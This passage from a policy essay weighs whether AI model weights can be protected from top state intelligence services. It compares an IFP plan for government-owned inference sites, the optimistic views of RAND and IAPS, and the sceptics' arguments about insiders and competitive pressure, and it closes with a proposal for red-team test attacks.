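The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a more ambitious plan for government-owned sites, run jointly with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Pilot sites would first run trained models and leave training for later. IFP says no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states.

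The case for optimism is strongest for sites that only run finished models. RAND claims that builders could construct secure ones today, based on strict partitioning, mathematical proofs about the software, and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that the size of the weights also helps, since nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation.

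Sceptics think that no organisation can protect model weights that are in constant use from a top state intelligence service for years. The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere, some people must have power over the machines, and the service can try every route until one works. Some also expect companies to refuse the necessary isolation and adopt something weaker under the same name. Competition gives companies a reason to do this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier safety commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

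The sceptics are probably right about a company that trains and studies new models every week, at least by 2028 or 2029 and without government help. Its staff have to change the software constantly, and some people must have the power to approve each change. The sceptics are less convincing about a small, fixed site that only runs finished models, where a theft that takes two years may yield little of value.

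Neither side has a decisive test. IFP proposes that American intelligence and military hackers carry out quarterly test attacks, some using insider credentials. These would come closest, because they would show whether one recruited employee could defeat several layers, which no calculation can settle.
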